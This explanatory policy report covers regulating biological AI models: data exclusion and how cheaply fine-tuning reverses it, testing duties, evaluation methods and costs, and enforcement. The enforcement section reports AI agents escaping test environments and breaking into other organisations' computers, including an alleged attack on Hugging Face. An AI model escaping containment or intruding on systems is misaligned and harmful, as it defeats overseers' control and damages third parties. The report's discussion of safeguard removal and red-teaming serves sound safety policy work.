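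The cost of data may explain why excluding dangerous material from training data seems more promising for general-purpose models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology. The models did much worse on those subjects but no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood more than ten times as much further training as models whose safeguards were added afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A person with the same search tool could read the information directly, so the model might not add much.

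Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse this exclusion would cost less than $100, so it would not be the main obstacle here either. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. One research collection of relatively harmless documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise. For protein models, by contrast, most of the relevant data are already public.

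Data exclusion is therefore probably a weaker safeguard for biological models than for chatbots. It could become stronger if governments restricted new pathogen data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for that approach, because their models needed data from a family of viruses to do well on that family.

### Duties on the original developer

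A law could require a developer to modify its own model before release, as a capable outsider might, and then test the result. This would show what people could do with the published weights, whereas testing only the released version might only confirm that the exclusion worked. One such test could also cover many later modifications that nobody would report. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) recommends new rules for original developers, with voluntary guidance to reduce the risks from modification.

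The extra training need not cost much, but it would produce the kind of model that the test is meant to guard against. The developer would have to keep that model secure, which many university laboratories would struggle to do. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, the excluded data or the code for further training. A shared government facility could do the training and keep the resulting models secure for small developers.

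Nobody can test every possible modification. A reasonable testing duty would cover cheap and foreseeable changes, such as training the model on data the developer left out, but not a large project that turned the model into something quite different.

California's SB 53 partly creates such a duty for the largest developers. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer "deploys" a frontier model if it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy. Catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risk from deployment. A large developer that published its weights would therefore probably have to consider what modified versions could do. Senator Warner's bill would go further, because it covers models of any size that someone could modify to perform well at dangerous tasks.

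### Duties on modifiers

The person who modifies a model knows what data they added and has the version that needs testing. Aviation offers a precedent, since regulators certify modifications to aircraft. But many people modify AI models, and they often have little money. Many of their models probably never appear in a paper.

The EU places duties on some of those who modify general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

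A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the new model's systemic risks.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. For biological risk, the threshold is far too high to catch the changes that researchers have studied. The largest model in Maiwald and colleagues' study is not general-purpose, so the guidelines would not apply to it, but it illustrates the problem. The model learned from about 315 billion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

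Original training: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹

One-third of that: about 1.9 × 10²¹

Restoring the lost performance: at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹

Someone modifying the model could restore its performance on viruses with about one-eightieth of the compute that would trigger the test. The gap is even wider for the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Their longest attempts to undo the exclusion used about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

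The compute test is only indicative, so the Commission could still act on a modification that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk. *Technology's Legal Edge*, a legal blog, reports that the Commission intends to judge the degree of change case by case. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who relied on the FAQ would have little reason to think that a small project was covered.

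SB 53 counts fine-tuning differently. Its compute total includes later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company can't stay under the 10²⁶-operation threshold by splitting its training into stages. But the act covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute.

This leaves a gap when two developers share the work. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company trains it further with another 10²⁵. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold, so a single company that did all the training would be a frontier developer. But neither company used that much itself, so on the most natural reading neither qualifies.

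Senator Romney's expired bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. This would have closed the gap, but it would also have required evaluations of many harmless changes. For biological models, it would be better to base the duty on the data that the modifier added. Someone who trained an open genome model on listed pathogen data might have to complete a questionnaire before publishing the result, while someone who adapted the same model to crop genetics would not.

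### Hosting platforms and users

Most people who publish weights upload them to a platform such as Hugging Face. A few platforms hold models from thousands of developers, so a regulator could reach many small developers through those platforms. A platform could ask each uploader which model they started from, what data they added and whether they tested the result. It could also remove a model at an authority's request, or limit downloads to users it had checked.

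A hosting platform can't easily tell whether a biological model is dangerous, and would be a poor choice to test it. If platforms were liable for every model, they might remove useful ones as a precaution. Developers could also move to another host or share files directly, and removing a model would not affect existing copies. It would be more realistic to require platforms to collect basic information and respond to official requests than to require them to evaluate models.

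The EU places the main duty on the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a general-purpose model to another organisation's repository, the provider is the developer rather than the repository. When a consortium publishes a model, the provider is usually its coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This at least gives a regulator someone to contact when a model has many authors.

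Responsibility could also fall on the user, since only the user decides to do harm. US federal law already makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. This leaves scientists free to use open models for legitimate work. But it may not deter someone who is willing to die in an attack or expects never to be caught, and punishment after a pandemic would not undo the harm. So user liability is a necessary part of the law, but it can't replace checks before release.

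### Should open developers be exempt?

Open release has large benefits for science. Other researchers can inspect and adapt a model and repeat its developers' results, and a laboratory that can't afford to train a model or pay for access can still use it. According to Newsmax, the researchers who called in *Science* for limits on pathogen data also wanted governments to make sure that biosecurity rules did not exclude scientists from poorer institutions and countries.

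Outside researchers have improved knowledge of biological safety by studying open models. Wei and colleagues could examine Evo 2's data exclusion because the model's weights were public. Maiwald and colleagues chose ESM-2 partly because its training code was relatively well documented. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them. If a duty to test led developers to keep models private, outsiders would find fewer weaknesses, and the public would rely more on developers' own claims.

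The EU accepts part of this argument. It exempts open-source models from documentation duties because it holds that open models support research and that publishing a model's weights and information about it already makes it more transparent. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Publishing a model's weights can replace some paperwork, but it does not show whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outside scientists may test it later, but by then anyone who wants to misuse it may have a copy. A company that finds a problem in a hosted model can change it for every user, whereas a developer that has released the weights can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. For a model with dangerous capabilities, open release is therefore a reason to test earlier. A general exemption for open models would also let a company avoid testing a risky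 model by publishing it.

Open developers can reply that the duty would be harder on them. If a test finds a problem, a company can still sell access through an interface with safeguards, while a university laboratory's only practical option may be not to publish.

This is a good reason to keep the duty narrow and to pay for hosting when a laboratory needs it, but a weaker reason to exempt a model that has already raised serious concern. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, suggests that academics may resist closed models but be more willing to adopt a culture of responsibility. A short questionnaire for most models, with full tests for a few, would fit that culture better than a general restriction on publishing weights.

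There are also options between open and closed release. Under the EU guidelines, a model can still count as open source if its developer verifies users for safety reasons, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly. The licence can also include proportionate limits on dangerous uses. But a research-only licence does not qualify, even though it might seem more cautious. The EU's exemption therefore depends more on whether the licence allows commercial use than on the model's biological risk.

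### People who fine-tune models at home

Someone with programming skills can now download an open biological model, rent a chip for a few hours and train the model further, making changes that once required an institution. This person may be a student, a retired scientist or a hobbyist, and usually has no biosecurity adviser, secure laboratory or budget for tests.

The AI Act can apply to individuals, since a provider can be a "natural person". But a person counts as a provider only if they supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. A person who fine-tunes a model for their own use has not supplied it to anyone. A hobbyist who shares a model for free is probably outside the Act too, but a consultant who gives one away to attract clients might not be.

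A duty to run a full evaluation would make little sense for such people. They could not organise an uplift study, and most would not know how to interpret a test of viral proteins. An amateur who tried to find out whether a model could produce something dangerous might create hazardous information. Somebody planning an attack would ignore the duty.

In most cases, a ban on harmful conduct suits individuals better than a testing requirement. It places no burden on a person who fine-tunes a model to study garden plants, and it applies to someone who helps make a weapon even if they used an untested model or no AI at all. But it does not cover a well-meaning person who publishes a dangerous model by accident, even though others can misuse the weights just as easily as if a company had released them.

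Lawmakers could require anyone sharing a modified biological model to state which model they started from and what data they added, probably on a form provided by the hosting platform. Anyone who had used listed pathogen data would have to wait for a free expert review before publishing. The law could also forbid anyone to publish a model they know has a specified dangerous capability. These rules would restrict what people may publish, so in some countries they would have to satisfy free-speech law.

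A duty to test would be largely unenforceable for private experiments, because a regulator could not find out what someone did with a downloaded model on their own computer without intrusive monitoring. Controls on sensitive data and DNA orders would do more to stop a dangerous private project, because the person would still need to get the data or DNA from someone else.

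## What an evaluation can show and what it costs a small developer

Requiring developers to test their models is fair only if they can meet the requirement, and worthwhile only if the results help someone make a decision. Some tests would cost a small university group more than all its other work combined.

No current method measures biological risk directly, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which sets out the plans of a group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. Some tests measure what a model can do, while others measure whether its safeguards hold or how much better people perform with its help. A chatbot could therefore pass a safeguard test even if its underlying model has a dangerous ability. To judge the risk, evaluators also need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what resources they have and how they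 would do it. A high score on a capability test matters most if the ability would remove an obstacle that would otherwise stop an attacker.

### Kinds of test, from cheapest to most expensive

A written risk assessment, in which experts judge a model without running it, usually costs the least. It creates no dangerous designs, but it can easily miss an ability that nobody has looked for.

Question sets measure what a chatbot knows and how well it reasons about biology. They are cheap to run once written. A low score can help rule out an ability, but only if the questions test for it and the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. NTI notes, for example, that a model's "reasoning effort" setting can change the score and that evaluators do not always report it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) likewise found companies' reports weak on test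 conditions and sample questions. High scores are also hard to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that leading models now beat experts on most biology question sets, so companies can no longer use those tests alone to rule out danger.

Computer-based tasks, such as those in ABC-Bench and ABLE, require an agent to do part of a project itself. Software can score most of the answers, so evaluators can repeat the tasks cheaply. A good score may still reflect memory more than skill. One open-weight model scored highest on an ABLE task while hardly using its tools, and Cai and colleagues suspect it was reciting its training data. These tasks also cannot show whether a design would work in a laboratory.

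In expert red-teaming, specialists search for dangerous help that a fixed test might miss. A single success proves that the model can give such help, but not how often it would or whether a typical user would benefit. If the red team finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the team may have lacked skill or time. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), of SecureBio, recommend using people with varied expertise, partly because novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when the model is wrong.

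Laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins show whether a model's designs work in practice. According to Aharony, researchers made 285 phages designed with the Evo models, and 16 of them, about 6%, worked. Computer scores alone could not have revealed that rate. However, a harmless organism may behave differently from a dangerous one, so success with phages is only indirect evidence about human viruses.

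Controlled trials compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

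Larger trials give more reliable answers, but mostly about the kind of people who took part. Their results depend on how well participants use a model as well as on what it can do. In the trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues reported, 40% never uploaded an image, although METR thinks images might have helped them troubleshoot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that members of the control group can use commercial chatbots at home, which would make a model's effect look smaller than it was.

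### Why chatbot tests transfer poorly to biological models

Evaluators developed most of these methods for chatbots, whose answers are easier to grade than a string of DNA letters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that it may be impossible to tell from the sequence alone how dangerous the resulting organism would be. Software that could predict this would itself be hazardous, because someone could use it to search for worse designs, and making the organism to find out would be even more hazardous.

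Another problem with uplift trials of biological models is choosing the control group. In chatbot trials, the control group can usually use the internet. A protein designer without a particular protein model might use an older model, different software or directed evolution, and each comparison would give a different estimate of uplift.

Developers can instead adapt performance tests they already use, such as ProteinGym's comparisons with laboratory measurements. The Johns Hopkins center also suggests FLIP, a set of protein tests that includes data on the stability of AAV shells, as a possible check on how well models design gene-therapy carriers. Since a vaccine designer and an attacker might want the same ability, a high score would be a reason to consider safeguards but wouldn't prove that the model should stay private.

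In 2026 there is still no agreed safety test for biological models. BioRiskEval, the framework that Wei and colleagues used to test Evo 2, comes closest for genome models. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 genomic models on 100 tasks under the same conditions, but it measures general performance, not safety. It also illustrates how overall rankings can hide large differences between types of task. A regulator should therefore not rely on an average score, because a model with a mediocre average might still be unusually good at tasks involving viruses.

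The NTI group plans to produce a shared classification of tests and a reporting template, which would make results easier to compare. The group will not certify models. None of these efforts yet gives a score above which releasing a biological model would be unsafe.

### How a test result becomes a decision

A test result can decide something only if someone has chosen a threshold, preferably before seeing the result. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed a way to choose thresholds for chatbots in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

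For biology, the framework requires participants to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. They write plans for a fictional attack, which nobody carries out. One group has only the internet, a second has the model from the start, and a third plans without the model and revises the plan with it the next day. Researchers can then measure separately how much the model helps people create a plan and how much it helps them improve one. Experts score each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had help from the model.

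The model provides "material uplift" if, on at least one measure, the improvement meets two conditions:

- it is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons; and
- it is at least 10% of the measure's full range.

Both conditions must hold for new and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with 527 participants and 67 experts, and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

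The procedure is clear, but the 10% rule could miss an important change in a small probability. If a model raised the estimated chance of a successful attack from 2% to 10%, the chance would be five times as high, but the rise of 8 percentage points would fall below the threshold. The model might still cross the threshold on another measure, such as accuracy.

The framework is also unclear about what should happen when the results are mixed. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases, above a separate threshold of 10%. Gupta and colleagues would declare overall uplift only if the model exceeded every threshold, but they also recommend safeguards and a new test when it exceeds the supplementary ones. The biology result could therefore count both as a pass and as a reason to act, so a law would have to specify how to treat it.

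Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that trials of practical laboratory skill should be judged by statistical significance. They think such trials will usually be too small, and participants too varied, for a simple pass or fail. They would rather record where participants got stuck and how the model helped. Such a record is probably more useful to a company improving its safeguards, but a legal duty needs a rule the developer can know in advance.

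Even a clear result would not directly measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift for novices, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

For small developers, the most useful part of Amazon's framework is setting thresholds before the trial. The trial measures what non-experts can do with a chatbot, not what experts can do with a specialised model. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially more difficult, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

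### What the tests cost

Published costs are scarce, and most of the available figures come from METR.

| Test | Published cost | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessment | None found | Probably days of expert time |
| Virology Capabilities Test (question set) | About $0.4 million to create (estimate) | Not given with the cost |
| LAB-Bench (question set) | $2.9 million to create | Not given with the cost |
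| ABLE (computer-based tasks) | None found | 11 experts for comparison, with up to 7 hours each |
| Expert red-teaming | None found | Varies with the model and the team |
| Los Alamos pilot | None found | 10 participants and a three-day task |
| Trial of 153 novices | $1.9 million | Four staff for over a year; participants worked over eight weeks |
| Amazon's uplift study | None found | 527 participants and 67 experts |

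Expert time alone can be expensive. The biology part of Amazon's study produced 184 plans, and experts graded each at least four times, for at least 736 gradings. If we assume, for illustration, that each grading took an hour and cost $100, the grading would cost about $74,000.

There also seems to be no published figure for the budget of a typical academic modelling project. The trial of 153 novices cost 190 times as much as the computing for RoseTTAFold, but that comparison leaves out salaries. If a university project employed three people for two years at $100,000 a year each, it would cost $600,000, less than a third of the price of the trial. A $50,000 evaluation would take about 8% of that budget, and a $5,000 written assessment less than 1%. A small group could reasonably be expected to pay for the assessment, but the evaluation might cost it several months of a researcher's salary.

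Developers could greatly reduce these costs by sharing tests, because most of the cost of a question set or a trial comes before anyone tests a particular model. If 100 developers shared a test that cost $400,000 to create, each would pay $4,000 plus the cost of running it. METR thinks the main barrier to more trials is finding capable staff, not money. The same may be true of biological models. Aharony believes that few people have the skills to evaluate them, and that those who do are either still in training or earning large salaries in industry.

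Time also limits testing, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models came out while the trial of 153 novices was running. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests used for each model are still a good guide. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do that, so it needs a quick and informative test before release, and biological models lack one.

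### The hazards of testing

Red-teaming a biological model can create dangerous designs. The Johns Hopkins center recommends using harmless substitutes, keeping the details secret, and limiting such work to small groups of vetted experts. It also sees little point in attacking a model's safeguards once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer fix what the testers find and an attacker could learn from it.

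*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how agents handle biosecurity risks, has 107 evaluations, but only two examples are public. Restricting the rest makes misuse harder and helps keep the answers out of future training data. It also means that outside scientists cannot easily check whether the questions are good, and a small laboratory cannot simply download the test and run it.

A US university can probably run most computer-based tests lawfully, because the White House policy of July 2026 mostly leaves computational research alone. It would face federal oversight if it wanted to make a dangerous design and test it in a laboratory. A trial with human participants normally needs ethics review. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that US rules may not require this review for studies without federal funding. The researchers still recommend it, and a review board approved their own study.

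A university can run some of these tests more safely than others. Scoring a model against published measurements creates little new danger. Retraining a model on the data its developer left out, or asking it for harmful designs, should be done in a secure facility. But if the government classified the results, a professor without a security clearance might learn only that the model had failed, and foreign students in the research group might not be allowed to know even that.

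Government testing also carries a diplomatic risk. The Johns Hopkins center warns that other countries could mistake US red-teaming with harmful agents for work on offensive weapons. This is another reason to use harmless substitutes and publish the general methods.

### Ways to lighten the load

A public testing service could do the expensive and hazardous work for many developers. The US already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, would establish a similar centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Developers could volunteer for classified or unclassified tests, including tests for biological threats. The centre would decide which systems qualified, based on their characteristics and capabilities, so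 it could include small biological models.

That budget would pay for about ten trials like the one with 153 novices, if the centre did nothing else. It would pay for more evaluations of biological models. In the earlier example of screening 1,200 models, the narrow questionnaire led to 75 full evaluations, which would cost $3.75 million at $50,000 each. But the centre would also have to work on cybersecurity, technical standards and foreign AI systems, and it could hire only 15 experts under its special hiring powers. Without a separate budget for biology, university models might wait a long time to be evaluated.

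A national laboratory could run the most sensitive tests. The Los Alamos pilot brought together biologists and specialists in AI and national security, a combination that few universities have. Companies might still hesitate to hand over a valuable model, so the tester would need to protect trade secrets as well as dangerous results.

If laboratories shared a test suite, developers could run the public part on their own computers, while a trusted evaluator ran the restricted part and returned only the result. The Johns Hopkins center recommends reserving grant money for testing, and that money could pay the evaluator. Hobbyists and start-ups without grants would need free access to the public service.

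Developers who test in good faith also need some protection, since a bad result could damage a model's reputation. The House Science Committee draft would exempt information that developers give the centre from public-records requests. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections would encourage developers to volunteer, but the bar on regulatory use goes too far for a compulsory system, because officials could learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to use the finding to restrict its release. A better rule would protect developers from penalties for a bad result from an honest test, as long as they reported it promptly and kept the weights private while officials reviewed it.

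### A proportionate ladder of duties

The duties below increase with the model's likely danger, and the developer's resources mostly determine who pays. A university group's high-concern model would therefore undergo much the same tests as a wealthy institute's, but the public would pay for them.

| Developer and model | Duty before release | Who does the work and pays | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
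| Individual or small group modifying a model with ordinary data | State the original model and the added data | The modifier, on a short form | Most people answer honestly, and ordinary data rarely add dangerous abilities |
| University or small company with an ordinary biological model | Complete a questionnaire and report relevant performance tests | The developer | A few simple questions can identify most models of concern |
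| Any small developer that used listed pathogen data or gave worrying answers | Have experts write a risk assessment, then run computer-based tests if doubts remain | A public service or the funder | Enough experts are available to respond within weeks |
| Well-funded institute or company with a high-concern biological model | Have independent experts test the model, including a modified version if the weights will be public | The developer pays; a secure facility does the hazardous work | The tests can detect abilities that matter outside the computer |
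| Large developer of general-purpose models | Run question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming for each major model, and help fund regular trials with people | The developer, with independent checks | Regular trials show whether the quicker tests are still a good guide |

The routine duties do not include laboratory work with harmless stand-ins, which would make sense only when computer-based tests left an important question open and a qualified laboratory could answer it safely.

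The assumption about computer-based tests is the weakest, because nobody has yet shown how scores for biological models relate to real harm. For now, a worrying score should lead to expert review and perhaps managed access, not an automatic ban. A reassuring score should not protect a developer who had other reasons to think the model was dangerous.

The ladder would also need deadlines. If the public service did not respond in time, a university with an ordinary model should be free to publish. A developer whose model had already raised serious concern should wait, but the government should have to finish the review by a fixed later date or tell the developer why it needed longer.

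## How duties could be enforced against companies, universities and individuals

To enforce a testing duty, a regulator has to learn that a covered model exists, check the developer's evaluation and respond if the developer breaks the rules. These tasks are easiest with large companies, which have offices, revenue and employees who can report wrongdoing. They are harder with universities and hardest with people working at home.

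### How regulators learn about companies' models

Regulators mostly rely on companies to report themselves. The European Commission expects providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be before training ends. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a state office publishes a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Journalists and rivals can then see which companies are missing, although the lists don't identify individual models. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal registry.

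California has no register, so its officials depend on company publications, incident reports and whistleblowers. Incident reports would rarely reveal a missed biological test, because most incidents that companies must report involve actual harm.

Employees may be the best source of information about a model that a company has kept to itself. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from punishing safety staff for telling the Attorney General about a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. This protection also covers dangers from the company's smaller foundation models, so a biosecurity specialist at a large company could report a model far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it was general enough to count as a foundation model. But legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed, according to an analysis published by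 the California Legislature, so a red-teamer on a short contract might not be protected.

### What a breach would cost a company

The table compares the maximum penalties, using a company with $10 billion in annual revenue as an example.

| Law | Main enforcer | Maximum penalty | Maximum for one violation by the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
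| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million if the breach lasted 30 days |

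The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.01% of the example company's revenue and about half the cost of the trial of 153 novices. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also lowered its fines during negotiations and dropped a requirement for outside audits. A company that broke several rules could pay several penalties, but a daily penalty gives it a much stronger reason to fix a problem quickly.

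The main penalties in all three states' acts apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers that ignore their lighter duties face no civil penalty under these acts. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a non-profit with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its turnover. Fines must be proportionate, and the provider has a right to be heard first, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, so a company can't escape a penalty by hiding its test results.

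Members of the public generally can't enforce these duties, even if officials do nothing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. In California, safety staff can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties.

### Enforcement so far

By mid-November 2026, no authority appeared to have penalised a developer for failing to test a model for biological risk. The main cases concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

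California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law.

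Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, the state would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court-ordered changes probably matter more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

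Neither of these legal grounds depends on SB 53's thresholds. California could therefore sue a small biotechnology company under the Unfair Competition Law if it misled customers about its safety tests. But such a lawsuit would come after the misconduct, and older laws do not specify which biological tests a laboratory should run.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for answers about security incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's complaint that OpenAI responded largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported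 that Bonta's office already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

The European Commission's requests for information in August included questions to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the AI Act has exemptions for research. If the Commission took that view, companies might also have to assess biological risks from models they used only internally.

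### Who should check the evaluation

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to conclude that it is safe, so most proposals add an outside check. The proposals differ on whether a private organisation or the government should carry it out.

Gottheimer favours government review because he thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. Clearances are especially important in biology because evaluators may need classified knowledge of past weapons programmes to judge whether a model's answer would remove a real obstacle. A private tester without that knowledge might misread the result.

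The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license private verifiers to assess very large developers. California legislators also considered independent evaluation in 2026, with OpenAI's support. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed verification, argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write one testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

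This partly answers Gottheimer's point about capacity, because private firms can often hire faster and pay more than agencies. His point about clearances also applies to private verifiers, but the government could clear their staff, as it does for defence contractors. The bill would also let a verifier subcontract specialised work, for example to biologists who already have clearance.

The more serious problem is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more customers. The bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on verifiers' independence from the industry. Revoking licences would help less with biological risk than Fathom suggests, because a verifier could miss dangerous abilities for years before anyone misused them. The government could find weak verifiers sooner by giving each one a model with known dangerous abilities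 and checking whether it detects them.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, verifiers would also assess whether a company's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a biological model, this could mean weighing new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic. That judgement goes beyond science, and elected governments are better placed to make it than a firm the developer pays.

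Government reviewers may lack expertise or staff. The NSA specialises in communications and cybersecurity, so it would probably need biologists from elsewhere. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can appoint outside experts from its scientific panel to evaluate a model, which eases the shortage without letting the developer choose the evaluator. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself.

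Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft bill being negotiated in the Senate would let the government stop the release of some advanced models, with a right to challenge the decision in court, but that negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. A reasonable compromise would be for private verifiers to check a company's routine testing, and for government experts to run classified biological tests and decide whether to block a release.

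### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of risk. The government would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

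These powers would be less useful for biology than they appear, because they would apply only to frontier models and only when a catastrophe was imminent, which could delay action. If a verifier found that a model could help make a virus more contagious but had no evidence that anyone planned to use it that way, the Secretary might struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent, even if waiting would be reckless. Fathom wants the bill to let the government make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The EU already has more flexibility. Christoph explains that the Commission can require safeguards, or even a recall, if a model poses a serious systemic risk.

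An emergency order would also do little after an open release, because other people would already have copies.

### Universities

A research funder can learn about a planned model before anyone trains it, because scientists describe their work in grant applications. The funder could ask what data and computing the project would use, and require any necessary evaluation as a condition of the grant. If a laboratory broke the condition, the funder could withhold money, end the grant or refuse future applications.

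The US government has threatened much harsher sanctions over dangerous laboratory work. President Trump's May 2025 order provides for agencies to revoke a violator's funding immediately and bar it from federal life-science grants for up to five years. They may also treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Imposing the same sanction for untested models would give universities a strong reason to supervise their laboratories, but it could also punish thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong, so officials might be reluctant to use it.

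A smaller sanction would be easier to apply. In the earlier example of a $600,000 academic project, the funder could hold back the last 10%, or $60,000, until the laboratory submitted its test results. That is more than the $50,000 assumed for a full evaluation, so skipping the test would not save money.

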